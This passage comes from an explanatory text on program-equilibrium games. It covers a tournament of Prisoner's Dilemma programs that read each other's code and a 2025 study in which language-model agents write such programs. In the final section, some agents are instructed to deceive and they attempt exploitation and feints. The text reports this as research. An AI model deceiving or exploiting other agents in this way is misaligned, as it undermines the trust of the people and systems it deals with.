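| K | simulates the opponent and copies its move, but also checks whether it can print itself exactly | 34 | 36.15 |
| Q | defects at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
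| N | defects if the opponent's code changes size, otherwise simulates it | 34 | 34.37 |
| P | variant of PrudentBot | 25 | 26.55 |
| T | defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot in two simulations, otherwise simulates it and copies its move | 23 | 26.43 |
| H, I, J | always cooperate | 24, 28, 26 | about 26.1 |

Entries K, N, P and T each combined several checks, but none of them accepted an opponent on any of M's three grounds. K's second check was a veto. K's author wanted it to defect against programs that didn't seriously simulate their opponents, and expected many more entries to simulate seriously. K defected against everyone in the original tournament, so its high score shows that defecting was a good strategy against this field, not that its checks worked well together.

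N's author used the size check to exploit programs that behave differently once they have reproduced themselves, but most of N's gains came from programs that ran simple tests, like the sample entry in the contest rules. According to the author, only random programs ever exploited N.

P and T mainly show how easily a complicated program can go wrong. P crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code in the usual way. P's author had also removed PrudentBot's check on DefectBot, fearing that it would make other cooperative programs less likely to cooperate with P, and regretted this after seeing three CooperateBots among the entries. T's author found bugs shortly before the deadline and cut the program down to the version in the table.

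One commenter posted a plan for a program closer to M. It would start with a copy test, then run the opponent against several DefectBots, and later simulate the opponent against programs that copy their opponent's move. The commenter hadn't decided what to do about CooperateBot, and never entered the program because they would have had to learn a new language.

A program's result depended heavily on the other entries. One person who submitted CooperateBot had first simulated a tournament among strategies people had discussed. CooperateBot ranked relatively high in that simulation because many of those strategies checked whether an opponent cooperated with it. In the reruns of the real tournament, the three CooperateBots came 16th to 18th.

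The random programs might also do much worse against a different set of opponents. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, a program that defects 80% of the time would average 1.4 against a program that simulates its opponent once and copies the result, while a program that always cooperates would get 3.

A tournament ranking also differs from a player's payoff because it depends on how well the other players do. An opponent's equal score is a problem for a player who wants first place, but not for one who only wants a high payoff. M never outscores a deterministic opponent it can simulate, so it can win a tournament only by finding more partners than others do.

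Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, in which many people used a much simpler test. Their programs cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that signalled cooperation, and otherwise defected. He doubted that this quite made sense, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing for programs with little computing power. The signal would be an unsound test for M, since a defector could include the string too. But it would let programs with different code recognise each other without a proof or a simulation, as long as their authors kept to the agreement.

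### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand such code. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to predict whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled all names in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

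A programmer could add a language model's prediction to M as a fourth test, but the test would not be sound at this level of accuracy. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. But even perfect predictions would leave M exploitable, as EBot is, because they only concern how the opponent treats an unconditional cooperator.

In the main experiments, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program that could read the opponent's code. The programs played ten rounds of a game, then the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs. This happened ten times per run, and each setup had ten runs. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and harm each other by taking coins of the other player's colour.

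The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. These instructions affected the code:

- The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and they imitated their opponent's program more than the other agents did.
- The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints.
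- The agents that simply maximised their payoff mixed exploitation and defence.

The deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents in either game. This suggests that deception gains little when the other side can read the code and respond, at least when the same model writes both programs. The result is weaker evidence about tests like M's, because the categories describe what a program is meant to do, not how it determines whether to cooperate. Unlike M, the programs also played ten rounds per match, so they could cooperate by responding to earlier moves without using the opponent's code.
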